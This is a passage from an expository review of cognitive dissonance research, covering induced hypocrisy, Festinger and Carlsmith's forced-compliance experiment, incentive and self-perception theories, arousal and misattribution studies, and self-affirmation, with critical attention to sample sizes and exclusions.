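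### Recalling one's own lapses

Another procedure, called induced hypocrisy, relies on the gap between what people are and what they want to be. Participants first recommend something they already believe in, such as conserving water, and then recall occasions when they failed to do it themselves. Unlike a student who argues for higher fees while opposing them, they don't have to say anything they disagree with. According to cognitive dissonance theory, their discomfort comes from the contrast between their advice and their conduct. They could reduce it by deciding that the advice was wrong, but that is difficult when they believe it and have just given it to other people, so it may be easier to start following it.

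Researchers therefore expect a change in behaviour more than in attitude. Dickerson and colleagues (1992), in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, cite a 1972 study of litter to show why the two need separate attention. Of 500 people interviewed, 94 per cent said they favoured picking up litter, but only 2 per cent picked up a piece the researcher had left nearby. Further arguments against litter would have been of little use to most of them, because they already agreed.

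Dickerson and colleagues tried the hypocrisy procedure on women at a campus sports centre who were about to take a shower. Some answered questions that reminded them they sometimes wasted water, some signed a notice urging others to take shorter showers, some did both, and some did neither. An assistant then timed their showers without telling them. Women who did both took significantly shorter showers than women who did neither, at about three minutes and 40 seconds compared with five minutes. Neither step alone produced a significant reduction.

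Other researchers applied the idea to safe sex. Baker (1994) notes in *Denial and AIDS Risk-Behavior* that a 1991 study found the procedure made students less likely to deny their risk and more likely to say they would use condoms. Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues tested whether students would act on such intentions in *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994). They varied whether students publicly advocated safe sex and whether they recalled their own failures to use condoms. At the end, the students could buy condoms with the money they had earned by taking part. The table shows the percentage who did so in each group of 18.

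| | Recalled their own failures | Did not recall them |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly advocated safe sex | 83% | 33% |
| Did not publicly advocate it | 50% | 44% |

Public advocacy alone did not increase condom purchases. After it, 33 per cent of students bought condoms, compared with 44 per cent of those who neither advocated nor recalled past failures, a difference of two students out of 18. Advocacy made a difference only when combined with recalling past failures. A purchase is stronger evidence than a rating because it costs money and does not rely on self-report. But people can buy condoms and not use them, and these students chose only minutes after the researchers had reminded them of their inconsistency.

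Small experiments like this one can exaggerate an effect, especially if researchers publish only their successes. Priolo, Pelt and colleagues therefore included nine unpublished studies alongside 29 published ones in a meta-analysis, *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (2019). Compared with control groups, people who went through the procedure had stronger intentions to behave as they had recommended and were more likely to do so.

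Priolo and colleagues could not conclude whether discomfort causes the change, as dissonance theory predicts, because few of the studies in their meta-analysis had measured discomfort.

They also found signs that recalling one's lapses can improve both intentions and behaviour without any advocacy. Dissonance could still explain this, since someone who believes in safe sex may feel inconsistent as soon as they remember not practising it. But the reminder may instead make people think about a risk they had been ignoring, which would not require hypocrisy or discomfort. In Stone and colleagues' experiment, recalling failures worked much better after public advocacy than without it, so advocacy may strengthen the effect even if it isn't essential.

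Researchers who study induced hypocrisy have observed behaviour directly, which Janis and Mann did not do, but their participants already agreed with what they were saying. The showers and condom purchases are good evidence that people can bring their behaviour closer to an attitude they already hold. They do not show that someone who argues for higher fees, and afterwards rates them a point more favourably, will act any differently.

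## Paid one dollar or twenty to tell a lie

The women who told others to take shorter showers believed their own advice. In the best-known experiment on cognitive dissonance, Festinger and Carlsmith instead paid men to say something they didn't believe. Each man had just spent an hour on a dull task, and agreed to tell a stranger it had been fun. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959) tested whether the size of the payment affected the men's own opinion of the task.

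In a 1953 study of when outward conformity leads to a real change in attitude, Kelman found less change after a large reward than after a smaller one, the opposite of what he had expected. The result fit Festinger and Carlsmith's theory, but they did not think it was conclusive. More people had complied when the reward was larger, so the groups may have differed in more than what they earned. A better test needed a request that nearly everyone would accept for either payment.

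### Spools, pegs and a stranger

Seventy-one male students at Stanford University signed up for a study called "Measures of Performance" as part of their psychology course. Each man spent half an hour putting twelve spools on a tray, emptying it and refilling it, with one hand. He then spent half an hour turning 48 square pegs, a quarter-turn at a time. The experimenter held a stopwatch and took notes as if measuring his speed, but the tasks were only meant to give every man the same tedious hour.

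The experimenter then told the man that the study was comparing two groups. His group started without knowing what to expect, while the other first met a student who pretended to have just finished and told them how enjoyable it was. Men in the control group heard only this explanation.

With the other men, the experimenter now became hesitant and a little embarrassed. He said that the student who usually played this part couldn't come, and that the next participant was already waiting. He offered the man either one dollar or twenty to fill in now and be on call in future. Twenty dollars then was worth more than $200 today.

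The woman in the waiting room worked for the researchers. After the man said something positive, she told him that a friend had found the experiment boring and had advised her to get out of it. Most men assured her that it was really very interesting. The researchers recorded the conversation with a hidden tape recorder.

Festinger and Carlsmith tried to make the interview that came next look separate from the experiment. Weeks earlier, the course instructor had announced that the department would interview some students about the experiments they took part in, to improve them. The experimenter took each man to an interviewer who did not know which group he was in. On the way, the experimenter remarked that most people found the tasks quite interesting. The control group heard this too, so the remark alone cannot explain a difference between the groups. It may, however, have encouraged anyone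 who already wanted to think better of the tasks.

The interviewer asked four questions. These are the average answers from the 20 men in each group whose data the researchers kept:

| Question | Control | One dollar | Twenty dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable were the tasks? (−5 to +5) | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| How much did you learn about your own ability? (0 to 10) | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.15 |
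| How scientifically important was the experiment? (0 to 10) | 5.60 | 6.45 | 5.18 |
| Would you like to take part in a similar one? (−5 to +5) | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The one-dollar men rated the tasks as mildly enjoyable, significantly above both other groups. The twenty-dollar men told the same lie, but their average rating was only 0.40 above that of the men who told none, a gap that chance could easily produce. Telling the lie was evidently not enough to change an opinion. The difference between the two paid groups corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of about 0.7.

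Willingness to take part again followed the same pattern, but the answers varied more and the differences were not significant. The question about learning served as a check because it had nothing to do with the lie. If the one-dollar men had simply been in a better mood, they would probably have given higher ratings on this question too, but they did not.

### Why a smaller payment should have a larger effect

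Leon Festinger had published his theory of cognitive dissonance two years earlier. In the theory, a cognition is any piece of knowledge, including an opinion or the awareness of having just done something. Two cognitions are dissonant if the opposite of one would follow from the other. A man who thinks the tasks were dull would normally say so, which makes "the tasks were dull" dissonant with "I told her they were fun". Festinger thought of dissonance as a drive, like hunger, that people are motivated to reduce.

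Other cognitions are consonant with the lie because they supply a reason for it. "They paid me" is one, and "I had no choice" would be another. Reasons of this kind are external justifications, because they lie outside the man's attitude to the task. Festinger and Carlsmith wrote that the total amount of dissonance is a function of

$$\frac{D}{D+C}$$

where *D* is the sum of the dissonances involving a particular cognition, here the knowledge of having told the lie, and *C* is the sum of the consonances.

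Suppose *D* is 4 for every man who lies. If one dollar contributes a *C* of 1, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If twenty dollars contributes a *C* of 16, the ratio is 4/20, or 0.2. These numbers are invented, and the theory gives no way to measure *D* or *C*, but it does predict that the men paid one dollar should be more uncomfortable.

The man cannot take back the lie without finding the woman again, but he can decide that the pegs were not so bad. If this lowers *D* from 4 to 1, the one-dollar man's ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The twenty-dollar man starts at 0.2, so he has much less reason to change his opinion. Attitudes should therefore change most when the payment is just enough to get the man to agree. If it is any smaller, he refuses to lie and has no discomfort to reduce.

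He could also increase *C*, for example by deciding that the lie had served important research. The one-dollar men rated the experiment's scientific importance highest, but the difference from the twenty-dollar group was only borderline significant, and the difference from the control group was even smaller. Festinger and Carlsmith described this evidence as weak.

In a critical review of the research in 1964, Natalia Chapanis and Alphonse Chapanis pointed out that a person has any number of cognitions in a given situation. The theory doesn't specify which ones to count. A man paid twenty dollars might think, "I've just taken a lot of money to deceive a stranger." If this thought raises his *D* from 4 to 16, his ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the predicted difference between the groups shrinks. Unless researchers can say beforehand what people will find inconsistent, they can adjust the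 theory to fit almost any result.

### The eleven men left out

Chapanis and Chapanis also objected that dissonance researchers discarded too many participants. Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 of their 71 men, seven from the one-dollar group, four from the twenty-dollar group and none from the control group.

Five of the eleven, three offered one dollar and two offered twenty, suspected that the real purpose was to study the effect of paying them to praise the task. Three others, one offered one dollar and two offered twenty, refused the job. The remaining three had all taken one dollar. Two of them told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to say otherwise, and the third demanded her phone number so that he could explain things later.

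Leaving out these three men makes changing one's opinion look like a more common response to a one-dollar lie than it was, though it seems reasonable to exclude a man who told the truth from a study of lying. The three dealt with the lie by avoiding it or arranging to correct it, neither of which required them to like the pegs.

Festinger and Carlsmith did not report these men's ratings, but their possible effect can be estimated. If all eleven had given the control group's average of −0.45, the one-dollar average, now for 27 men, would fall from 1.35 to 0.88, and the twenty-dollar average, now for 24 men, would fall from −0.05 to −0.12. The gap would shrink from 1.40 to 1.00 and might no longer be statistically significant. The exclusions probably didn't create the whole effect, but they could have made the evidence for it look considerably stronger.

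The groups were small. Heino (2016), in *The legacy of social psychology*, calculated that the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.9 but only a 50 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.64, so the effect it found may well be exaggerated. Heino also estimated that the comparison between the one-dollar and control groups should raise an undecided reader's confidence in the effect from 50 to about 75 per cent, which is respectable for a single experiment but modest given how influential this one has been.

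Heino also found that three of the twelve averages, 3.08, 5.18 and −0.62, are impossible if twenty people gave whole-number ratings, because the second decimal place would have to be 0 or 5. Heino suspected careless reporting or a mistake in the stated sample sizes. A single half-point answer in each of those groups would also explain the averages, and people speaking to an interviewer might well say "three and a half". None of the three is an enjoyment rating, so the main result is not directly affected.

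### Did the one-dollar men argue harder?

The one-dollar men, like Janis and King's improvisers, may have put more effort into what they said and so persuaded themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the men to test this. Two raters, who did not know how much each man had been paid, read the transcripts and judged how positive, varied and convincing the men's statements were, and how long they kept to the subject.

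The twenty-dollar men, whose opinions barely moved, if anything argued harder than the one-dollar men. They scored slightly higher on all five ratings, averaging 5.50 out of 10 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.79, and 8.19 for time spent on the subject, compared with 6.74. None of the differences was significant.

This is good evidence that the one-dollar men had not said more in favour of the tasks, but a recording cannot capture what they thought silently. Festinger and Carlsmith had also given the men their main points in advance (it was fun, it was intriguing, it was exciting), and the conversation lasted two minutes. The men had little chance to persuade themselves, so the result doesn't rule out that self-persuasion matters when people have to come up with their own arguments.

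### Incentive theory

Janis and his colleagues explained the effect of payment differently, in what became known as incentive theory. According to Schlenker and colleagues, incentive theorists held that money encourages people to argue well and rewards them for doing so. More pay should produce more attitude change. In Janis's version, people scan for favourable arguments when they associate the task with good outcomes, but not when they associate it with bad ones.

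On this view, twenty dollars for a two-minute chat may have had little effect because it seemed suspicious. The exclusions offer little support for this, since three of the men who voiced suspicion had been paid one dollar and two had been paid twenty. Others may have been suspicious without saying so.

Janis and J. Barnard Gilmore (1965) offered people either one dollar or twenty to write a short essay against their own views, making clear that they could refuse. The people offered twenty dollars were suspicious of the amount, but they tended to change their attitudes more than those offered one dollar. The difference was not statistically significant. This result does not fit dissonance theory, but it also casts some doubt on the idea that suspicion limited attitude change in Festinger and Carlsmith's twenty-dollar group.

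In the same year, Elms and Janis varied who was supposedly paying. They asked people to write an essay arguing that American students should spend all four years of college in the Soviet Union, a plan that the Soviet government supposedly liked and the American government doubted. The interviewer claimed to work for either the US State Department or the Soviet embassy. Attitudes moved towards the position argued in the essay only among people who received the larger sum from the supposed State Department interviewer.

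Incentive theory explains this fairly naturally. Generous pay from a trusted sponsor makes people receptive, while money from a Cold War adversary makes them wary. Dissonance theory would have predicted the most change among people who worked for the Soviet embassy for very little pay, since they had the weakest excuse for doing so.

Rosenberg (1965), in *When dissonance fails*, argued that the original result came from participants' worries about how psychologists would judge them, which Rosenberg called evaluation apprehension. Someone who has just accepted a surprisingly large payment may suspect that the researcher is testing whether money can buy their opinion, and they can show independence by refusing to change it. In that case, large payments lead people to hide a change in attitude or to resist it on purpose.

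Rosenberg repeated an earlier essay-writing experiment with changes meant to make participants worry less about being evaluated. This time attitudes changed in direct proportion to payment, and the effect extended to a related attitude that the essay had not addressed. Rosenberg inferred the role of evaluation apprehension from the success of his predictions, and he acknowledged that it should be studied more directly. Festinger and Carlsmith's men also may not have felt much of this worry, because they gave their opinions to someone who was supposedly evaluating the department's experiments. But the experimenter who had paid them walked them to the interview.

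Schlenker and colleagues noticed a flaw in the strategy Rosenberg attributed to participants. The researcher usually doesn't know what a participant thought beforehand. If someone takes ten dollars to write in favour of a policy and then rates it terrible, the obvious conclusion is that they did it for the money. A person who wants to avoid looking bribed would do better to claim a moderate opinion.

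### Speaking to someone and writing anonymously

In 1966 Carlsmith, Barry Collins and Robert Helmreich got both results in one experiment. They gave male high-school students a dull task and offered them 50 cents, $1.50 or $5 to praise it. Half told a young woman, secretly working for the researchers, that it was fun, and the others said so in an anonymous essay. Among those who spoke to the woman, the worst paid came to like the task most, as in 1959, but among the essay writers it was the best paid.

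The three researchers suggested that writing the essay had not produced dissonance. People can list arguments for a view they reject without feeling inconsistent, and college students may even regard being able to do so as "the hallmark of the open-minded". The student writing in favour of higher tuition fees for a committee that wants arguments on both sides could easily see the task this way. Rosenberg thought the essay writers had done more of the thinking that leads to self-persuasion. In his view, dissonance theory might apply to simple acts such as a brief lie, while incentive theory applied to the more complicated work of arguing a case.

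Helmreich and Collins (1968), in *Studies in Forced Compliance*, tried to separate these explanations by keeping the task similar and changing how publicly people performed it. Five earlier attempts to produce more attitude change with less pay had all failed, using essays that people had to write publicly. This time they asked 66 men at the University of Texas to record a talk in favour of government limits on family size, an idea that more than 95 per cent of the students surveyed had rated 0, 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 30. The men received 50 cents or $2.50 and a card with four arguments, to which they could add their own.

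One group gave their names on a video that a psychology class would supposedly watch, and promised not to tell anyone their real views until the end of the semester. A second group also gave their names on a video, but recorded another one explaining why they had made the first. The third group recorded only their voices and remained anonymous.

In both video groups, the men who received 50 cents changed their attitudes significantly more than those who received $2.50. In the anonymous group the better-paid men changed more, but not significantly. The effect of payment differed significantly between the public and anonymous recordings, which suggests that people need to feel committed to what they have said for a smaller payment to change their attitudes more. Rosenberg's distinction between simple acts and complicated arguments can't easily explain this, because all three groups argued the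 same case.

The 50-cent men who could not explain themselves gave an average rating of about 19, on the favourable side of the midpoint. Students usually soften towards higher fees by only one point, so this is a far larger change. With only eleven men in the group, it may well be an overestimate. Three others, half of all the refusals in the study, declined to take part after hearing the same offer. If their ratings would have stayed at 1, including them would lower the group's average to about 15, still a large shift from an average near 1.

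Helmreich and Collins had predicted that letting the men explain the lie in a second video would weaken the effect of payment, but the reduction was not significant. Perhaps the men felt silly trying to explain themselves, or felt bad about deceiving the class even briefly. Taking back a statement may also do little to relieve dissonance.

### Freedom to refuse

Linder, Cooper and Jones (1967), in *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude*, thought that Rosenberg's procedure may have accidentally made participants feel committed to the essay before they learned what they would earn. If so, the payment could not have influenced their decision, and they could not later see it as a good or bad reason for writing the essay.

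Linder and colleagues first varied how free people felt to refuse. Smaller payments changed attitudes more among people who felt free, while larger payments did so among those who felt less free. Their second experiment followed Rosenberg's procedure closely, and attitudes again changed more with higher pay. When the researchers altered the procedure so that people could realistically decline after hearing about the money, attitudes changed more with lower pay.

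This explains part of the conflict. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, the men knew the pay before they agreed, and three turned the job down. If the experimenter had ordered them to speak to the woman, the order would have justified the lie however much they earned.

But dissonance theory cannot explain why more pay increases attitude change among people who have little choice. Suppose an order adds 12 to *C*. The ratio becomes 4/17, or about 0.24, with one dollar and 4/32, or about 0.13, with twenty. Dissonance is low in both cases and lower with more money, so the theory predicts little attitude change for either payment and no more for the larger one. Something else must produce the increase, such as the better arguments or pleasant associations that incentive theorists had proposed.

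In *Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution* (1973), Bobby Calder, Michael Ross and Chester Insko had 108 women tell someone that a boring task was interesting, and varied the pay, the freedom to refuse and whether the lie caused any harm. When the lie did harm, women who could refuse changed their attitudes more for less money, while those who had to comply changed them more for more money. Neither effect appeared when the lie did no harm. But a 1996 study that Buttlar and colleagues cite found that people could change their attitudes even when they weren't responsible for a bad outcome.

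### Looking as though one took a bribe

Schlenker and colleagues suspected that the effect of pay depends on what accepting the money seems to reveal about a person. They paid students 50 cents or $2.50 to record a talk against wearing seat belts, supposedly for younger pupils who would probably believe it. After the talk and the payment, the experimenter told some students that unseen observers were interested in how behaviour relates to moral values, and told others that the observers were interested in how it relates to opinions on a topic. The students then rated how much they agreed that seat belts are dangerous and that people should not wear them, on a 13-point scale. Students who gave no talk averaged 3.4.

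| What the observers were supposedly studying | Paid 50 cents | Paid $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on a topic | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Moral values | 3.6 | 5.2 |

The worse-paid students agreed more when the experimenter mentioned opinions, as dissonance theory predicts, but the better-paid students agreed more when the experimenter mentioned morality. Neither effort nor the quality of the arguments can explain the reversal, because the students had finished speaking by then. More likely, the students paid $2.50 now worried about appearing to have sold their opinion, and claimed not to have disagreed so strongly in the first place.

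The reversal was statistically significant, but the increase with pay under the moral instructions was not significant by itself. A dissonance theorist could also argue that the remark about morality made taking the money feel worse, increasing real discomfort as well as embarrassment. Even so, the experiment shows that a sentence spoken after the lie can alter the rating, so researchers cannot assume that a person's opinion had settled by the time they finished talking.

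Schlenker and colleagues thought the same concern could explain Elms and Janis's result. The State Department's interviewer represented a government that disliked the plan, so people who took a large sum from that interviewer may have felt a need to show that they had not acted only for money. Schlenker and colleagues also described an experiment by Jozef Nuttin, in which students wrote an essay against their own views and some were secretly offered extra points to rescue an exam result. Those offered the points changed their attitudes much more. If external justification always reduced the need to change one's mind, such a valuable reward should have made them change less.

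Daryl Bem questioned whether discomfort was needed to explain the original result, since people might infer their opinion from what they had said and how little they were paid to say it. The broader idea that a reason for an act can limit its other effects also appears in inoculation prompting, a method of training language models.

As dissonance researchers turned from money to choice, they came to treat greater attitude change among people who felt free to refuse as the standard sign of dissonance. But the evidence was already mixed in the 1960s. In the 1966 speech experiment, *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change*, neither choice nor reinforcement after the speech had an overall effect. The people who changed most combined high self-esteem with little need for approval. So choice might matter only for some people, or much less than the theory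 requires. The 39-laboratory study of 2024 also found no effect of offering a choice.

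## Inferring an attitude from one's own behaviour

Festinger and Carlsmith used the men's later ratings of the tasks to infer that those paid a dollar to lie had felt uncomfortable. They did not measure the discomfort itself.

In the mid-1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed an explanation that did not involve discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, as an observer would. In one of Bem's examples, a man is asked whether he likes brown bread and answers, "I guess I do, I'm always eating it." His wife could have answered for him from the same evidence.

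The theory starts from an account of how children learn words for feelings, which Bem took from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. A parent teaching a child the word "pain" cannot feel the child's pain, so must rely on signs such as a grazed knee or crying. The child therefore learns to describe inner states partly from signs that other people can also observe. Bem suggested that adults still rely on such signs, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear.

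Suppose the interviewer asks a man who was paid one dollar how enjoyable the tasks were, and he has no definite feeling about them. He remembers telling a stranger that they were fun. A dollar seems too little to make him say something untrue, so he concludes that he must have meant it, at least in part. A man who was paid twenty dollars remembers saying the same thing, but he sees the money as an obvious reason for saying it. He disregards what he said and judges the tasks by something else, such as the half-hour he spent turning pegs.

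Both theories therefore predict more attitude change for less pay, but Bem's theory predicts this because a larger payment makes the lie poor evidence of what the man thinks.

Bem's 1965 experiments used coloured lights in place of money. Participants first answered questions about themselves, truthfully under one light and falsely under another. Then, with one of the lights on, they looked at cartoons they had earlier rated as neutral and said on request that each was very funny or very unfunny. Their opinions moved further towards what they had said under the "truth" light than under the other. The lights were neither a payment nor an excuse for what participants said, but may have affected how much they trusted their own words.

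### Observers who judged a stranger

If the one-dollar men judged their own attitudes as an observer would, observers should be able to reproduce their ratings. In 1967 Bem played 75 students a recording that described the spool and peg tasks without calling them dull. A third of the students then estimated how much a participant called Bob had enjoyed the tasks. The others also heard that Bob had accepted either one dollar or twenty to praise the tasks to the next participant, and listened to him do it. The conversation was the same for both payments. The table compares the observers' average estimates with the original men's ratings, on the scale from −5 to +5.

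| | Control | One dollar | Twenty dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The men's own ratings, 1959 | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Observers' estimates, 1967 | −1.56 | +0.52 | −1.96 |

The observers gave lower ratings throughout, but they too thought that the one-dollar man had enjoyed himself most. They had told no lie, so they had no discomfort to reduce. This shows that the information available to an observer is enough to produce the pattern, but not that the original men used it. For example, a colleague may guess from a woman's cancelled meeting that she is ill, while she knows it from her headache.

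In 1968, Russell Jones, Darwyn Linder and colleagues objected more specifically that Bem's observers did not know what the person had thought beforehand. If observers hear that a student was paid fifty cents to write in favour of higher fees, they may reasonably guess that she always liked the idea, since supporters need less persuading to write such an essay. They would then be guessing who agrees to do the task, rather than whether anyone changed their mind. When Jones and colleagues told observers about the person's initial attitude, the observers no longer reproduced the dissonance result.

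Bem replied that this gave observers something the original participants might not have had in mind, because a student's earlier opinion may no longer be prominent in her memory by the time she finishes the essay. Bem and Keith McConnell tested this in 1970 with 48 students in three groups. They asked some of the students, after an essay, to recall the attitude they had reported earlier. These students tended to remember an attitude close to their new one, as though they had not changed.

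This supports Bem's reply, but dissonance theory can explain it too. People can remove an inconsistency by believing that they were always fairly relaxed about higher fees. Reminding people of their earlier attitudes did not settle the matter either. Mark Snyder and Ebbe Ebbesen (1972) found that a reminder reduced attitude change, as Bem would expect, while Michael Ross and Ronald Shulman (1973) found that people changed their attitudes despite a reminder. A dissonance theorist could accept either result, because a reminder may make the inconsistency more uncomfortable but may also make the old attitude harder to abandon.

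Calder, Ross and Insko's experiment on lying about a boring task also included observers, who had more information than Bem's. Each observer watched one participant do the task and tell the lie, then estimated how much she had enjoyed the task. Across the different levels of pay, the estimates closely followed the participants' own ratings. But the observers attributed the least enjoyment to women who had been free to refuse. On Bem's account, they should have attributed the most enjoyment to these women, because freely given praise is better evidence of a sincere opinion than praise that someone else has demanded.

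The estimates also depend on what observers attend to. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who focused on the person attributed the behaviour to the person's motives, while those who focused on the situation attributed it to outside pressures. A successful simulation may therefore reflect the observers' instructions as much as how participants judge themselves.

### Blaming a pill for the discomfort

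The two theories do disagree about discomfort. If people change their attitudes to relieve an unpleasant feeling, they should change less when they think the feeling comes from something else. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested this in an experiment with 77 first-year male students, reported in *Dissonance and the pill* (1974). Each student took a pill in what he thought was a separate study. The experimenters told some students that the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and the rest that it would have no side effects. The students then wrote essays against their own views, with either a lot of choice or very little.

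Among students who expected no side effects, those with more choice changed their attitudes more. This difference almost disappeared among students who expected the pill to make them tense, and was largest among those who expected it to relax them. Dissonance theory explains all three results. Students who feel uneasy after writing the essay can blame a pill they expect to make them tense, and then have no reason to reconsider the policy. If they expect the pill to relax them and still feel uneasy, they may conclude that the essay has upset them a great deal.

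Self-perception theory has no obvious explanation for this. If an observer knows that a student wrote the essay freely, learning that the student had also taken a pill would not normally change the observer's guess about the student's opinion.

However, the groups were small. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists the sample sizes of about a hundred induced-compliance experiments. Zanna and Cooper's analysis used 70 men in seven groups, an average of ten per group. With two groups of ten, the chance of detecting a difference reaches 80 per cent only if Cohen's *d* is around 1.3, about four times the 0.31 found in the 2024 tuition study.

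Cooper, Zanna and Peter Taves used real drugs in 1978, with 60 participants in six groups. They told everyone that the pill was a placebo, but gave some people a sedative and others an amphetamine. *Dissonance Arousal* (Croyle and Cooper, 1983) reports that people who freely chose to write the essay changed their attitudes more after the amphetamine. After the sedative, they changed no more than people who had taken a placebo and had little choice. The amphetamine also changed the attitudes of people who had little choice, even though dissonance theory predicts that they would feel little unease. They presumably noticed the drug's effects and, not knowing the cause, took them for unease about the essay.

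This is more direct evidence that arousal matters, because the drugs changed people's bodies as well as their expectations. But a sedative can also make people think less about what they are writing, and an amphetamine can make them more enthusiastic about it. Either effect could change how much people persuade themselves, even without dissonance.

### Measuring arousal

Croyle and Cooper tried to measure the arousal directly. To check that their procedure changed attitudes, they first asked 30 Princeton students who opposed a campus alcohol ban to list arguments for or against it. They then repeated the procedure with another 30 students from the same population (one fell ill during the session) while recording their heart rate and skin conductance.

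Skin conducts electricity slightly better when people sweat, and small spontaneous rises in conductance become more frequent under stress. Croyle and Cooper counted these rises in the three minutes after each student finished writing, and adjusted for the number he had shown at rest beforehand. The table shows averages for groups of about ten students. The first column shows how far their attitudes moved towards the side they argued for, on a 31-point scale.

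| Essay | Attitude change, first experiment | Skin responses, second experiment | Heartbeats per minute, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the ban, free to refuse | 7.2 | 8.1 | 70.7 |
| Against the ban, free to refuse | 2.4 | 4.6 | 72.1 |
| For the ban, little choice | 2.5 | 5.5 | 70.2 |

Students who freely chose to argue against their own view showed significantly more skin responses than students who freely chose to argue for it or who argued against it without a free choice. Heart rate did not differ between the groups. Croyle and Cooper thought this was because it is a cruder measure of emotional stress.

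But the students in the second experiment did not change their attitudes. The average shift was 0.2 of a point, with no significant difference between the groups. Croyle and Cooper thought the students had blamed the recording equipment for their tension, as Zanna and Cooper's students had blamed the pill. To prevent this, they had the experimenter remark before the essay that the initial tension from being wired up seemed to have gone. But the experimenter had begun by mentioning that everyone felt some initial uneasiness about the recording, which may have encouraged the students to blame it.

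The explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the students what they thought was making them tense. One experiment found attitude change without measuring arousal, and the other found arousal without attitude change, so neither shows that the most aroused people were the ones who changed their minds. Sleegers and colleagues warn that misattribution can make dissonance theory hard to refute, because researchers can explain attitude change as people reducing their dissonance and a lack of change as people blaming their discomfort on something else.

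The students may also have been embarrassed in front of the experimenter. Some psychologists who thought participants were mainly trying to control how they came across had by then accepted that such people feel socially anxious. Croyle and Cooper conceded that nobody yet knew how to separate that anxiety from dissonance in an experiment. Their skin measurements are therefore evidence against a version of self-perception theory in which people calmly draw conclusions about themselves, but not against the possibility that the students were embarrassed.

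### Discomfort before and after the change

People sweat when they are pleasantly excited as well as when they feel bad, so sweating more does not show that someone feels bad. Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, tried to separate arousal from negative feeling. They noted the criticism that people associate pills with unpleasant experiences, and so may interpret their feelings more negatively after taking one in the pill experiments. They gave 60 participants something other than a pill to attribute their arousal to, and concluded that people change their attitudes to reduce the negative feeling, whether or not their bodies remain aroused.

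Andrew Elliot and Patricia Devine (1994) had participants write in favour of a policy they opposed and report how uncomfortable, uneasy and bothered they felt. Some reported these feelings before giving their attitude to the policy, and others did so afterwards. Those who reported their feelings first reported more discomfort than a comparison group. Those who gave their attitude first had already become more favourable to the policy and reported less discomfort, as one would expect if changing an attitude relieves the feeling that prompted it.

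Elliot and Devine's first experiment had 40 participants in four groups. The second, with 72 in three groups, repeated the result and checked whether self-perception could explain the fall in discomfort. Asking people how they feel may affect what they do next, so Elliot and Devine could not measure the same person's undisturbed feelings both before and after they gave their attitude. They compared different people instead, and those who gave their attitude first also had slightly longer to calm down before reporting their feelings.

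Even so, measuring participants' emotions is closer to Festinger's original idea than the skin measurements are, and it is surprising that researchers took so long to do it. Harmon-Jones, Willardt and Harmon-Jones observe in *Discrete emotions of dissonance* that most dissonance research did not measure emotions, and that more recent studies have found discomfort and tension. Buttlar and colleagues note that students who argued for higher fees in the 2024 tuition study also reported more discomfort than students who wrote about something neutral.

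### Positions people can accept

Even if discomfort is real, Bem's explanation may still be correct in cases without it. Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed in *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) that each theory applies to a different range of positions. A person's latitude of acceptance covers every position they find tolerable, including some they wouldn't choose, and their latitude of rejection covers the positions they object to.

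A student who wants fees to stay the same might tolerate a rise in line with inflation but object to a 20% rise. If she writes an essay arguing for the smaller rise, she isn't defending anything she objects to, so she has no reason to feel uneasy. She may infer from her essay that she is more flexible about fees than she had thought. If she argues for the larger rise, she should feel uncomfortable, and any change in her attitude would be a way of reducing that dissonance.

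Fazio and colleagues tested this by giving some participants an outside explanation for any tension they felt and comparing them with people who had little choice about what they endorsed. Among participants given this explanation, those who freely endorsed a position they could accept changed their attitudes more than the low-choice group, but those who freely endorsed a position they rejected did not. Discomfort therefore seemed necessary for attitude change only when people endorsed a position they rejected.

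The division is sensible, and it explains why experiments on mild and extreme positions might disagree. But the experiment had only 48 participants, in six groups of eight, and half of its case depends on finding no change in one comparison. With so few people, it could easily have missed a moderate change.

On this account, self-perception also plays only a limited part in counterattitudinal advocacy. Students who rate a substantial fee increase at 1 or 2 out of 9 are mostly arguing for something they reject, so their one-point shift should come from dissonance. But a student who would tolerate a small increase might write an essay that defends only a small increase, so researchers who assign a topic can't be sure which position each student has defended.

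### Inconsistency, consequences and self-respect

The evidence for discomfort helped dissonance theory survive Bem's challenge, but it didn't establish what people were uncomfortable about. Festinger had thought inconsistency was enough. Cooper and Fazio proposed in 1984 that people feel dissonance when they believe they are responsible for something unwanted that they could have foreseen. On this view, people are motivated to change their attitude only if they also interpret their arousal as unpleasant and attribute it to what they did. A student who argues for higher fees should therefore feel little dissonance if she knows the committee will throw her essay away. Calder, Ross and Insko's result, in which pay affected attitudes only when the lie did harm, fits this view well.

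Claude Steele and Thomas Liu suggested in 1983 that people change their attitudes after writing a counterattitudinal essay because the essay threatens their view of themselves as good and competent. If so, a reminder of something else they value about themselves should help, even if it has nothing to do with the essay. In their experiments, people who wrote the essay and then answered questions about a value that mattered to them did not change their attitudes. Someone who cares about art, for example, could restore her self-respect by answering questions about art, and leave the contradiction between her essay and her opinion unresolved. This is hard to explain with Festinger's version of dissonance theory, in which the contradiction itself drives the attitude change.

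One of those experiments had 76 participants in six groups, and another had only 24 in four. *The reinstatement of dissonance and psychological discomfort following failed affirmations* later combined the idea with Elliot and Devine's measure of discomfort. Some participants affirmed a value and then received feedback that contradicted what they had said about themselves. They reported more discomfort than people who affirmed the value without being contradicted, and more than people who received the same feedback without a strong reason to feel dissonance. The feedback was therefore probably not the only cause of their discomfort.

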